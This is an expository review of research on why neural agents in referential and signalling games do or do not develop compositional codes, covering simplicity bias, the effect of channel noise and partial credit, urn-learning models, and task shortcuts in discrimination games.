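Neural networks tend to learn simple functions more readily than complex ones, which is called simplicity bias. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description. Nobody can calculate it exactly in general, but the length of any description of a code is an upper limit.

Ren, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, first describe a code by listing the message for every object. With k attributes of v values each, and as many messages as objects, this takes vᵏ · k · log₂ v bits. For the 16 objects above, that is 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 bits. A compositional code needs only a list of symbols for the four colours and another for the four shapes. Each list takes 8 bits, and one more bit specifies which attribute comes first, so the total is 17 bits. With eight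 values per attribute, the full list takes 384 bits and the compositional code takes 49.

So compositional codes are rare, but Ren and Sutherland (*Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, 2024) show that they are the simplest of all one-to-one codes by this kind of measure, and argue that gradient descent usually favours simple solutions. Ren (*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, 2025) also reports that networks learn simpler mappings faster. The bias may even precede training. *Neural Redshift* (2024) cites a finding by Goldblum and colleagues that language models with random weights are already biased towards low-complexity sequences.

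In 2020, Ren and colleagues tested the bias on agents from a discrimination game with eight colours and eight shapes. They taught ready-made codes to untrained senders and receivers. One code was perfectly compositional, and another was a shuffled version of it with a topographic similarity of 0.21. Both senders and receivers learned the compositional code faster. When a sender was learning a code with low topographic similarity, its own messages first became more regular than the code, scoring higher on that measure, and then fell back to the code's level.

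Codes A and B, the compositional and entangled codes for four objects, illustrate their explanation. When a sender learns a message for one object, the update also pushes similar objects towards the same symbols. Suppose the sender learns that the green square is ab, which is correct in both codes. The red square and the green circle each differ from the green square in one attribute, so the update pushes both towards a in first place and b in second. In code A, two of these four pushes are right, because the red square is aa and the green circle is bb. In code B, only one is right, because the red square is still aa but the green circle is ba. These counts are the same whichever object the sender learns first, so each example helps the sender more in learning code A than code B.

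Pairs of agents often do not settle on compositional codes. In the same study, pairs that trained together without interruption ended up with an average topographic similarity of about 0.3. Ren and colleagues print one of these final codes in full, and it scores 0.23, hardly more than the shuffled code. Topographic similarity rose at the start of training, as simplicity bias would predict, but it did not keep rising.

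A likely explanation is that the bias and the reward act at different times. The sender in a referential game isn't given a code to learn. It tries out messages, and training reinforces the ones that work, whether or not they fit a pattern. Once enough of them work, the pair earns nearly the full reward, and a change by one agent alone would lower it. The bias can influence which messages the sender tries first, but it can do little to reorganise a code that already works. Ren and colleagues address this with iterated learning, in which new agents repeatedly have to learn the code, so the bias can influence it each time.

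The number of objects probably matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression in two parts: a description of the network's rule and a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. Which rule gives the shortest total depends on the amount of data, and in the paper's experiments networks switched between rules in much the same order as an ideal compressor. The theory is about supervised learning, where the right answers are given, so applying it to agents that invent their own code is speculative. Still, for 10,000 objects with two 100-valued attributes, a full list of messages takes about 133,000 bits and a compositional code takes about 1,330. This saving is far larger than with 16 objects, which fits the finding that agents generalise much better when there are many possible objects.

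*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a similar calculation to show that codes required only to be unambiguous and short will typically be far more complex than compositional ones. The usual objectives do not favour simpler codes, so that preference has to come from the learner or from an extra term in the objective.

### Simple in terms of what?

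The 17-bit figure is based on a description that can refer to colours and shapes. If the description has to use shape and the crosswise attribute instead (the one that groups the red square with the green circle), code B has a shorter description than code A. A simplicity bias therefore favours codes that are simple in terms of the features the network extracts from its input, which may not be the attributes the experimenter has in mind.

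In Guo's experiments with numbers, the sender saw a set such as {A, A, B} as separate items, so it had to count them itself. For comparison, Guo wrote a compositional code in which one symbol gives the number of As and another the number of Bs. New receivers that had to reproduce the set learned the agents' own code faster than this compositional one. But new senders learned the compositional code faster than an invented code of the same length.

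The agents' code was regular in a different way, as it tended to give similar messages to sets with similar quantities. It scored 0.32 on ordinary topographic similarity, which counts how many of the numbers differ. Guo then measured the distance between sets by how far apart the quantities were, so that two As are closer to three As than to five. On this measure, the agents' code scored 0.60 and the compositional code only 0.38. Numerals do not reflect this closeness, since the word "two" is no more like "three" than like "five".

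Guo then gave the sender the counts directly, with a separate input unit for each possible number. With this input, the closer a code was to being compositional, the faster both senders and receivers learned it.

*The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of input in a related discrimination game: the counts themselves, images of the objects, and unordered bags of items. Compositional codes were the easiest to learn in most cases, but receivers in the bag condition learned the agents' own code more easily, and senders in the image condition learned both equally well. Pairs that simply trained together did not arrive at a compositional code with any of the three inputs, even the counts, for which such a code was easiest for both agents to learn. This is further evidence that agents do not necessarily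 find the code that would be easiest to learn. The researchers report only one run per condition, though they say that earlier runs gave similar patterns.

Kuciński and colleagues' first theorem is about the choice of attributes. They prove that if all combinations of attribute values are equally likely, they remain equally likely after any relabelling, because a relabelling only moves equal probabilities around.

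If someone relabels the four objects so that "colour" means the crosswise attribute, code B becomes the compositional one. The data stay the same, because the objects are unchanged and appear just as often as before. No method can therefore work out from the data alone that colour and shape are the "real" attributes. Kuciński and colleagues conclude that something else has to favour them, such as the design of the networks, the form of the input or the loss. They compare their theorem to a result by Locatello and colleagues about using networks to separate the underlying factors in data without supervision.

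The condition that all combinations are equally likely matters. Suppose instead that 70% of objects are red and 60% are square, independently of each other. Then 42% are red squares and 12% are green circles, so the crosswise attribute groups 54% of objects together. If this attribute were independent of shape, red squares would make up 0.54 × 0.60, or about 32%, of all objects. They actually make up 42%, so a learner looking for independent attributes would have a reason to prefer colour to the crosswise attribute. But experimenters usually balance their object sets, which removes such clues.

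### How noise and partial credit break the tie

The second theorem of Kuciński and colleagues describes one way to favour particular attributes. This method requires a noisy channel, which sometimes replaces one symbol with another, and partial credit, so that getting one attribute wrong is penalised less than getting two wrong.

Suppose each symbol is replaced with probability e, independently of the other. With an alphabet of two, a becomes b and b becomes a. The receiver knows the code and names the object that matches the message it gets.

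In code A, each symbol gives one attribute, so each error makes exactly one attribute wrong. With two symbols, the average number of wrong attributes is 2e.

In code B, the result depends on which symbol changes. Take the red square, which is aa:

- If only the first symbol changes, the receiver gets ba and names the green circle, so both attributes are wrong. This has probability e(1 − e).
- If only the second symbol changes, it gets ab and names the green square, so one attribute is wrong. This also has probability e(1 − e).
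- If both symbols change, it gets bb and names the red circle, so one attribute is wrong. This has probability e².

The average number of wrong attributes is therefore 2e(1 − e) + e(1 − e) + e² = 3e − 2e², and it is the same for the other three objects. This exceeds 2e by e(1 − 2e), which is positive whenever e is between 0 and 1/2. With e = 0.1, the results are:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
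| Rounds with both attributes right | 81% | 81% |
| Average number of wrong attributes | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Noise alone does not favour the compositional code, as the first row shows. With all-or-nothing reward, a round succeeds only if both symbols arrive intact, which has probability (1 − e)² for either code. Partial credit alone does not favour it either, because without noise neither code ever produces a wrong attribute.

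The theorem extends this to two or more attributes, as long as they all have the same number of values, each message has one symbol per attribute, and the alphabet has one symbol per value. The loss is the average of H(number of wrong attributes), where H is any non-negative function that always increases. If the alphabet has V symbols and the noise is below (V − 1)/V, a one-to-one code minimises this loss if and only if it is compositional. This noise limit is 0.5 for an alphabet of two symbols and 0.8 for five. At the limit, every symbol is equally likely to arrive whatever the sender chose, so the message carries no information.

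The proof uses the fact that, below this limit, small changes to a message are more likely than large ones. Similar objects should therefore have similar messages, so that the most likely errors do the least damage. If a code breaks this rule for some object, one other message is too close to that object's message and another is too far away, and swapping the two lowers the loss for that object. A compositional code follows the rule for every object at once, because the number of symbols that differ between two messages equals the number of attributes that differ between their objects.

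The idea that noise could favour compositional codes goes back to Nowak and Krakauer in 1999. Kuciński and colleagues credit them with showing that combining words is optimal in a noisy environment, given a particular measure of fitness.

### What noise did to trained agents

Kuciński and colleagues tested this by training agents on images of 3D objects with four shapes and four colours. The sender saw an image and described it with two symbols from an alphabet of five. The receiver had separate outputs for colour and shape, and the loss summed their errors, so getting only one right still earned partial credit. The researchers ran each noise level with 100 different sets of starting weights.

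| Noise | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 97% |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 89% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 59% |

The 95% confidence intervals for topographic similarity were 0.76 to 0.82 without noise and 0.84 to 0.90 at a noise level of 0.1, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. In a second set of images, topographic similarity rose from 0.71 without noise to 0.86 at a noise level of 0.12. Without noise, accuracy was high whether or not a code was compositional, so the reward did not favour compositional codes in these training runs.

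The theorem allows noise of up to 0.8 for this alphabet, but the benefit peaked at about 0.1 and disappeared by 0.2. The theorem shows which code is best, not whether agents can find it, and it assumes the receiver already knows the code. Real receivers have to learn the code from corrupted messages, which gets harder as the noise increases. Delaying the noise seemed to help. Topographic similarity reached 0.85 when the researchers raised the noise from 0 to 0.15 after 200 training updates, and 0.90 when they waited for 2,700 updates.

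Falling accuracy also makes compositionality scores harder to interpret. A code that conveys only one of the two attributes has a topographic similarity of about 0.7, and it can score close to 1 on positional disentanglement, because that measure ignores symbols that never vary. Something like this seems to have happened when Kuciński and colleagues cut the images into small tiles and shuffled them. At a noise level of 0.1, the agents had an accuracy of 25%, a topographic similarity of 0.68 and a positional disentanglement of 0.97. A pair that always named one attribute correctly and guessed the other from four options would also be right 25% of the time.

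But this does not explain the peak in the main experiment. At a noise level of 0.1, the 80 runs with accuracy above 85% had an average topographic similarity of 0.91, higher than the average for all 100 runs. At a noise level of 0.16, the 47 runs with accuracy above 90% averaged 0.96. Selecting successful runs may exaggerate the effect, but noisy training can still produce codes that are both accurate and very nearly compositional.

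The effect was less clear in some variations. With an alphabet of four, the case the theorem covers, training was less stable, and the results at low and medium noise varied too much to tell apart. With an alphabet of eight, noise up to 0.08 brought no improvement, and topographic similarity peaked at 0.88 with noise of 0.24. With three attributes, topographic similarity rose only from 0.76 to 0.80, and with four, from 0.68 to 0.74.

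The more compositional codes also did not automatically extend to new objects. When Kuciński and colleagues left some combinations of colour and shape out of training, agents trained with noise did not describe those combinations in line with the rest of their code. The agents improved quickly once training included the missing combinations, mostly within about 50 updates.

### Where the structure came from

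Topographic similarity was 0.79 even without noise, far above the 0.2 expected of a random code. Something in the set-up was already favouring colour and shape. The two obvious candidates are the sender's image-processing layers and the receiver's separate outputs.

Kuciński and colleagues tested the outputs by scrambling the labels. They randomly rearranged the 16 combinations of colour and shape and relabelled them with two new attributes of four values each. One value of a new attribute might cover red cubes, green spheres and two other unrelated combinations. The receiver still had two outputs, but now had to report the new attributes.

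Without noise, topographic similarity was 0.59 on the scrambled attributes, compared with 0.79 on the ordinary labels, so the images or the layers that process them probably make colour and shape easier to encode. But 0.59 is still far above 0.2, even though the scrambled attributes correspond to nothing simple in the images. The structure must have come from the receiver's separate outputs and the loss that scored them separately.

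With noise of 0.12, topographic similarity rose to 0.87, the same as for ordinary labels. So noise favours whichever attributes the loss is based on, even arbitrary ones, rather than colour and shape in particular. Codes based on arbitrary attributes would look disorderly to anyone who checked them for colours and shapes.

This also suggests why agents can develop some structure when the channel is perfect. Holistic and compositional codes earn equal reward only when they are finished and never fail. Early in training, the sender chooses its symbols partly at random and the receiver often misreads them, so they make many errors even without channel noise. If the loss gives partial credit, codes whose errors are mild have an advantage during this period. Kuciński and colleagues do not test this directly, but they remark that low levels of added noise get lost among the other sources of noise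 in training. In a discrimination game with all-or-nothing reward, like the one Ren and colleagues used, the loss does not score attributes separately, so this advantage would be weaker or absent.

### When noise favours other codes

Kuciński and colleagues warn that under more general conditions noise might favour error-correcting codes that are not compositional. Their theorem assumes exactly as many messages as objects, which rules this out. When there are more messages than objects, a sender can add redundancy, and the best way to do so may be to mix attributes.

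Suppose the sender describes each of the four objects with a message of five symbols, each a or b, and the noise level is again 0.1. If each symbol has to give a single attribute, the sender does best by repeating the attributes, for example giving the colour three times and the shape twice. The receiver takes a majority vote for each attribute and breaks ties by guessing. It gets the colour wrong 2.8% of the time and the shape 10% of the time, an average of 0.128 wrong attributes per message.

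Suppose the sender gives the colour twice and the shape twice, and makes the remaining symbol depend on both colour and shape, as the second symbol does in code B. If the two colour symbols disagree, the receiver can work out the colour from the shape and the mixed symbol, and it can recover the shape in the same way. The receiver can therefore correct any single error, and the average number of wrong attributes falls to 0.085. Partial credit and noise now favour a partly entangled code, because one mixed symbol can help the receiver correct errors in either attribute. Kuciński and colleagues leave open which conditions favour compositional codes in general.

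## Learners that treat each message as a single unit

The simplest learners in the philosophical literature keep a separate record for each message, so whether two messages share a symbol has no effect on what they learn. They therefore arrive at a code at random, unlike neural networks.

### Urn learning

*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) describes the learning rule with urns and balls. In the game with four objects and two-symbol messages, the sender has an urn for each object, which starts with one ball for each message. The receiver has an urn for each message, which starts with one ball for each object. The sender draws a ball from the target's urn and sends the message on it. The receiver draws a ball from that message's urn and names the object on it. Both players then put their balls back, and if the answer was right, each adds another ball of the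 same kind.

Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, traces the rule back through psychology to Richard Herrnstein's 1970 matching law, and from there to Edward Thorndike's 1898 law of effect. Under the matching law, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to the rewards it has brought so far.

Three rounds might go like this:

1. The target is the green square. The sender draws ab, and the receiver draws "green square" from its ab urn. Both add a ball, so the receiver's chance of giving this answer to ab rises from one in four to two in five.
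2. The target is the red square. The sender draws aa, and the receiver draws "green circle" from its aa urn. The answer is wrong, so nothing changes.
3. The target is the green square again. The sender draws ab, and the receiver answers correctly. Its chance of doing so next time is now three in six.

The receiver's urns then contain these balls:

| Urn | Red square | Red circle | Green square | Green circle |
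|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| ba | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bb | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The aa urn is the same as at the start, and a thousand more successes with ab would not change it. If this pair happens to settle on code A, the compositional one, the receiver is still using a lookup table with four unrelated entries, even though the code looks perfectly regular from outside. If bb had never come up in training, the receiver would respond to it at random.

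Renaming the messages would not affect the learning rule, so a pair that reaches a one-to-one code is equally likely to reach any of the 24. Eight of these are compositional, so a third of the successful pairs will seem to have discovered colour and shape. With 16 objects, almost no successful pairs will reach a compositional code.

Many pairs never reach a one-to-one code. In Barrett's simulations of a million rounds each, 22% of pairs failed with four objects and 59% with eight. The failed pairs got stuck using two signals for one object and one signal for two others. Without a penalty for failure, nothing undoes such habits. When Barrett also removed a ball after each wrong answer, the success rate with four objects rose from 78% to 99%.

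### Two senders and one receiver

Barrett also designed a game that forces the players to combine symbols. Two senders see the same object, and each sends one symbol, a or b, without knowing what the other has sent. The receiver sees both symbols and knows who sent which, so the senders act like the two positions in a two-symbol message. To succeed every time, the senders must divide the objects into pairs in two different ways. For example, one sender might use a for squares and b for circles, while the other uses a for red and b for green.

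In 2,000 runs, 73% of teams found a complete code, compared with 78% in the game with one sender and four separate signals. The other teams ended up succeeding about three-quarters of the time. With eight objects and three senders, about a third of teams found one.

Urn learners are equally likely to divide the objects by colour, by shape or crosswise. In two thirds of the successful runs, one of the senders should therefore end up signalling the crosswise attribute, as in code B. Barrett concludes that the categories in a successful language may look like natural kinds and yet be purely conventional.

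Even when the senders divide the objects by colour and shape, the receiver still has one urn for each pair of symbols. Brochhagen (2015), in *Minimal Requirements for Productive Compositional Signaling*, points out that the a in ab therefore need not be related to the a in aa. *Pyow‑Hack*, a paper on ordered signals, adds that the two symbols could equally be independent statements, one from each sender.

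LaCroix (2025), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, makes the objection precise by asking what happens when one symbol changes. Suppose one sender names an object's shape and the other its colour, and the colour sender forgets its word for red and adopts a new one. In Freeborn's (2025) version, from *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, the new word is "rouge", and the receiver knows no French. If the receiver understood the parts of the message "square rouge", it would still know the object was square.

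The information that a message gives about an object, in bits, is

log₂ [ P(object | message) / P(object) ].

Before the change, every message identifies one object out of four, which is log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. After the change, a listener who still understands "square" can narrow four objects to two, which is 1 bit. The urn learner has no record of "square rouge", so it starts a new urn with one ball for each object and gets 0 bits. Half of all messages contain the new word, so the average falls from 2 bits to 1.5 for a listener who understands the parts, and to 1 for the urn learner. Freeborn simulated the ordinary receiver and replaced a symbol after 50,000 rounds, and the receiver lost almost one bit. LaCroix concludes that the code is compositional for the senders but not for the receiver.

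### Letting learning spill over

One remedy is to let a success with one message also strengthen similar messages. Michael Franke proposed a model of this kind in 2014, which Brochhagen describes in detail. The model has simple states, such as 0 and 1, and complex states, such as 01, and its signals are likewise a, b and ab. A complex item has a similarity of s, between 0 and 1, to each of its parts. When a signal succeeds for a state, every other pairing of a state and a signal also gets a share of the reward, equal to the similarity between the two states multiplied by the similarity between the two signals.

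Suppose the sender has often succeeded with a for 0 and b for 1, equally often, and now sees 01 for the first time. Each earlier success with a for 0 added s × s to the pairing of 01 with ab, and so did each success with b for 1. But each success with a for 0 also added s to the pairing of 01 with a alone, because the signal was identical and only the state differed. In the same way, each success with b for 1 added s to the pairing of 01 with b. If we ignore the starting weights, the chance that the sender chooses ab is

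2s² / (2s² + s + s) = s / (1 + s),

which is never more than a half. The sender can use a combination it has never tried before, but the single symbols compete with it. Franke added a second rule that weakens competing pairings. Even so, Brochhagen puts the chance of establishing a structured convention at no more than 50%.

Freeborn objects that the modeller has to supply the similarities in advance, and that the results depend heavily on them. Brochhagen objects that the agents still can't generalise a pattern, so learning to combine "red" with "car" does not help them to combine "orange" with "bike". In Brochhagen's variant, rewards also spill over to pairings with the same pattern. In two of the three set-ups, this had a significant effect on whether the agents' conventions were compositional, though not on how often they reached a convention. But this variant also assumes that the agents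 can already recognise the parts of signals and states.

*Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (Steinert-Threlkeld, 2016) builds in a different connection between messages. The sender can put a sign for "not" in front of any basic signal, and a fixed rule determines the response to "not m" from the response to m, so anything the agents learn about m also changes how they use "not m". With this connection, simple reinforcement learners communicate better in complex worlds, and they easily learn what the negation sign means once they know the basic signals. LaCroix notes that the model explains why compositional signals might be useful, but not how they arise.

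LaCroix also describes a later proof by Steinert-Threlkeld (2020) about what such games can produce. It assumes that the agents talk about a fixed set of states, that success means identifying the true one, and that messages are fixed-length sequences. Under these conditions, any compositionality is "trivial", meaning that a message picks out whatever fits all its parts, as "red square" does. To get nontrivial compositionality, Steinert-Threlkeld trained neural networks with attention on a game in which the available objects changed each round. Some of their signals named a dimension such as size, and others indicated whether the target was highest or lowest on it.

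### Receivers that learn from the parts

Freeborn agrees with LaCroix about the ordinary receiver but thinks the problem has a simple cause. A receiver with an urn for each pair of symbols can learn only about whole pairs, so Freeborn keeps the game the same and changes what the receiver records.

The "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each symbol. After a success with "square red", it adds a ball for the red square to both the "square" and "red" urns. If each of the four objects has been communicated successfully ten times, then, ignoring the starting balls, the "square" urn holds ten balls each for the red square and the green square, and the "red" urn holds ten each for the red square and the red circle. When "square red" arrives, the receiver adds up the contents of the two urns.

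| Object | Balls in both urns | Chance, drawing in proportion | Chance, softmax with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 20 | 50% | 98.7% |
| Green square | 10 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Red circle | 10 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Green circle | 0 | 0% | 0.0% |

If the minimalist receiver drew balls in the usual way, it would be right only half the time. Freeborn therefore uses a softmax function, which exaggerates the differences between the numbers of balls. In this example, it gives an object with x balls a probability proportional to exp(x/T), where a lower "temperature" T favors the object with the most balls more strongly. In simulations, the senders and the minimalist receiver arrived at a working code. Replacing a symbol then lost almost half a bit of information, about as much as a listener who understands the other symbol should lose.

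Freeborn's "generalist" receiver keeps records for single symbols and for pairs. It chooses its answer from the record for the whole pair, so it reaches a working code as often as the ordinary receiver. The records for single symbols make a difference when a new symbol, such as "rouge", appears. If the receiver starts from scratch with every combination that contains "rouge", it loses almost a full bit of information. If it assumes that "rouge" is independent of what it has learned about "square", it falls back on its record for "square" and loses almost half a bit, but it recovers more slowly because the old balls in its urns outweigh the new ones for a long time.

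Freeborn argues that drawing in proportion to past rewards is as arbitrary as using the softmax function. Freeborn also accepts that the receiver's final answer still depends on the whole message, but says the important thing is how the receiver gets from the parts to the answer.

A third objection is that these receivers have the solution built in. Freeborn replies, less convincingly, that they are more general learners, which could also learn other logical operations, such as "one or the other but not both". This is true of the generalist, but the minimalist adds up separate evidence from each symbol, so it cannot learn an answer that depends on whether two symbols match.

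The minimalist receiver also does not favor compositional codes. In any one-to-one code, only the right object has balls in the urns for both symbols, so code B works as well as code A. This receiver also cannot handle new combinations. If the green circle never came up in training, the "circle" urn contains only red circles and the "green" urn only green squares, so the receiver will answer "circle green" with a red circle or a green square.

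Both results depend on the receiver treating each object as a single answer. Suppose it had to name the colour and the shape separately, still using an urn for each symbol. In code B the colour is red if the two symbols match and green if they differ, so every urn fills with equal numbers of red and green balls, and the receiver can only guess. In code A it learns the colour easily, so this receiver would favour the compositional code.

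A learner with a separate urn for each word could also handle new combinations, given enough variety. For example, it might have had ten successes with every combination of ten colours and ten shapes except the green circle. When it receives "circle green", green has 90 balls from the "green" urn, while each of the other nine colours has only ten from the "circle" urn. With only two colours and two shapes, the colours would tie at ten balls each. A similar effect may partly explain why neural agents generalise better when each value is paired with many others.

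### LaCroix's wider objections

LaCroix argues that changing the learning rule cannot solve the problem, because the test depends only on how the players behave at one moment, regardless of how they learned to. On this view, only a different kind of game can solve it. Freeborn's simulations are a counterexample, at least to the claim about the test. The players, rewards and messages are the same as before, and the receiver keeps its partial information. The loss of a full bit came from giving every pair with the new symbol a fresh urn, which is an assumption about the learner.

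*On the Evolution of Compositional Language* (Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms, 2020) describes a different game. An executive sender decides which of two basic senders should speak, and an executive receiver tells the basic receiver how to interpret what it receives. Sometimes only one attribute matters, and in one version every signal reduces the reward. The agents then benefit from having one sender for each attribute, whose symbol is useful by itself.

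In *Biology and Compositionality* (2019), LaCroix goes further and argues that compositionality is the wrong thing to explain, at least for researchers who want to learn from biology. Many animals communicate, but most of the evidence for compositional signals came from a few species of African forest monkeys. Putty-nosed monkeys, for example, have one call for eagles and another for leopards, and combine the two when the group should move on. The meaning of the combination does not obviously derive from the meanings of its parts.

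The last common ancestor of these monkeys and the great apes lived about 25 million years ago. If it had the beginnings of compositional signalling, almost all its descendants must have lost them, while the human line developed them into language in two million years or less. LaCroix finds this implausible and concludes that, if language evolved gradually, researchers should not look for its origins in compositionality. LaCroix instead proposes reflexivity, the ability to use existing signals to influence how later communication develops.

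The premise is weaker than it was in 2019, because field researchers have since reported compositional combinations of calls in wild bonobos. The argument is also about how human language evolved, so even if it is right, people who build artificial agents can still want codes that extend to new objects and ask why their agents don't invent them.

### From urns to neural networks

The simplest learners, which use urn learning, are holistic because they have nowhere to store what a symbol means across messages. They would remain holistic with any reward and any number of objects. Agents that look up whole signals in a table of past successes, as Talebirad and colleagues' language models could, have a similar limitation.

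Most neural agents do not treat each message as a single unit. A recurrent network such as a GRU represents the symbol a by the same list of numbers wherever it occurs and applies the same weights at each step of the message, so an update after a success with ab usually changes the response to aa as well. Freeborn observes that the minimalist receiver is a very simple neural network, with one layer of weights between symbols and answers. In the game with 10,000 possible objects, Chaabouni and colleagues' agents got nearly every new object right, whereas an ordinary urn learner would have got about one in 10,000 right.

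Shared weights make this kind of generalisation possible but do not guarantee it. A large enough network can still memorise its messages one by one. The agents that failed with only 100 possible objects shared weights in the same way.

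## What the task requires a message to say

A network that can give each symbol its own meaning may still not do so if the task doesn't require it. In an ordinary referential game, the sender never has to communicate "red" by itself. Each round is about one whole object, so the message only has to distinguish that object from the others.

A discrimination game can require even less. If the candidates differ in brightness, a signal for "the brighter one" is enough, and the message need not convey colour or shape. The task might therefore explain both why agents don't name attributes separately and why their messages sometimes omit attributes.

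### When separate words pay off

*The evolution of syntactic communication* (Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen, 2000) presents a mathematical model of the idea that composition depends on what there is to talk about, and *Major Transitions in Language Evolution* (Plotkin and Nowak, 2001) restates it. In the model, a population of speakers talks about events, each of which combines an object with an action, such as a lion running. The speakers can have one word for each whole event, or a noun for each object and a verb for each action.

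People in the model are born knowing no words, learn them from others, and die. A word survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other person on average. If that average is R, the share of people who know the word settles at 1 − 1/R.

Suppose there are n objects and n actions, and a fraction p of the n² combinations matter, all equally often. Each person gets b chances to learn a word and remembers it with probability q. Then

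R(event word) = bq / pn², R(noun) = R(verb) = bq / 2n.

The 2 is there because each chance teaches either a noun or a verb. A noun comes up more often than a word for a whole event, since the same noun occurs in pn different events. But people who use separate words need two of them for each event. When R is large, the share of people who lack the noun, the verb or both is about 1.5/R(noun), while the share who lack the event word is 1/R(event word). Separate words therefore do better when

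1.5 × 2n/bq < pn²/bq, which simplifies to pn > 3.

So separate nouns and verbs work better only if each word occurs in more than three relevant events on average. With ten objects and ten actions, that means more than 30 of the 100 combinations must matter. The threshold is higher if nouns and verbs are harder to remember than words for whole events, because people also have to learn how to combine them. Plotkin and Nowak suggest that many animals may understand the world in terms of objects and actions but have too few things to communicate about to benefit from separate signals for them.

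The threshold does not predict what neural agents do. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, objects had two attributes with ten values each, so each value belonged to ten objects, well above the threshold of three. The agents still failed on new combinations. Separate words have an advantage in the model because people repeatedly have to learn the language from scratch, which does not happen to two agents that train together. One idea from the theory might still apply to them: a word for a part is worth having if the part recurs in many different messages.

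### Shortcuts in discrimination games

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found that agents could play the game without any concept of what was in the pictures. They repeated an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues in which both agents see the same two photographs, always of different kinds of thing. The sender knows which one is the target and sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In a second version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, so the agents cannot rely on the details of a particular picture. The agents receive each photograph as a list of 4,096 numbers, produced by a network already trained to recognise objects.

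After training, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced these lists with random numbers. The table gives the success rates. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random numbers do not depict anything, so the agents could not have been naming kinds of object. When the researchers made the other member of a random pair the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols apparently meant something like "the one with more of this property". Showing the agents different photographs reduced the number of successful training runs from 96 to 19 out of 100, but it did not remove the shortcut.

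This sender could compare the two candidates because it saw both. In many referential games the sender sees only the target, so it can't compare candidates directly, but other shortcuts remain possible. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) considers a game in which the receiver must find the sender's image among 128. Agents could win by computing a kind of hash, a short code based on low-level details, perhaps even on individual pixels. Such a code would identify a picture without describing anything a person would notice in it.

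Agents can also leave out attributes that are clear in their input. In *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not* (Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues, 2019), objects had five attributes with four values each, for 1,024 possible objects. The sender had 1,100 symbols, enough to give each object its own, and the receiver had to choose between the target and one random distractor. The agents used only about 50 symbols and were still right 98.6% of the time.

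The agents could ignore so much because a code that names only three of the five attributes would still succeed 99.2% of the time. Such a code needs 4³ = 64 symbols. A random distractor matches the target on all three attributes in only one of every 64 rounds on average, and the receiver guesses correctly in half of those. In each run, the agents' symbols carried more information about three of the attributes than about the other two, though which three varied. When Dessí and colleagues gave one attribute the same value in 75% of objects, so it rarely helped to tell them apart, the agents almost entirely ignored it.

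But a code can leave out attributes without being holistic or entangled, since a symbol can still mean "red" and nothing else. In these experiments, though, the messages carried 5.46 bits of information on average, while the information they gave about each of the five attributes separately adds up to only about 3.0 bits. Since the attributes were independent, the remaining 2.4 bits or so must have been about combinations of attributes, as with the second symbol of code B.

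More distractors make the game harder, but not always hard enough to require a different message for each object. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) gave the receiver five candidates. The 463 objects were familiar things, such as cats and sofas, described by lists of attributes, such as having a tail or being black. With messages of up to two symbols, agents used only 31 different messages for 363 training objects and were right 92% of the time. If each message covered the same number of objects, the best possible score would be about 94%. In a reconstruction game that rewarded only exact answers, 31 messages would allow a score of at most 31/363, or 8.5%.

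The agents in this study could also exploit correlations between real-world attributes. Animals with fur usually have tails, for instance, so a message does not need to convey both. With messages of up to ten symbols, accuracy was 98.5% in training and 81.6% on new objects with ordinary combinations of attributes. Accuracy fell to 42.6% when Lazaridou and colleagues made up objects by combining attributes at random, such as a square, red, furry, metallic thing. Guessing would give 20%. This suggests that the messages partly described familiar clusters of attributes rather than each attribute separately.

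The choice of distractors also affected which objects shared a message. When distractors were random, the agents tended to use the same message for similar objects. Lazaridou and colleagues then chose distractors that often appear with the target in photo captions, so that a goat might appear alongside a sheep. The agents now had to distinguish goats from sheep, and objects that shared a message became less alike. With messages of up to five symbols, the median similarity of these objects fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

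Lazaridou and colleagues also trained agents on raw images. These agents struggled to produce structured messages, apparently because they first had to discover which properties of the objects varied. Agents can find shortcuts based on low-level details more easily in pixels than in a list of attributes.

### Sending only what the receiver needs

All these agents send less than a full description. Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) measured how much less in *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*. In their first game, the sender sees an eight-bit number and the receiver sees some of its bits. The sender sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 1,024, and the receiver must output the whole number. If the receiver knows five bits, the message needs to carry only the other three, although the sender sees all eight and has enough symbols to send them.

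In successful runs, the information in the messages stayed close to this minimum and rose steadily as the researchers hid more bits from the receiver. During training, messages lost information if they started with too much and gained it if they started with too little. But when the receiver already knew the whole number, the messages carried unnecessary information. The receiver ignored them, so nothing pushed the sender to simplify them.

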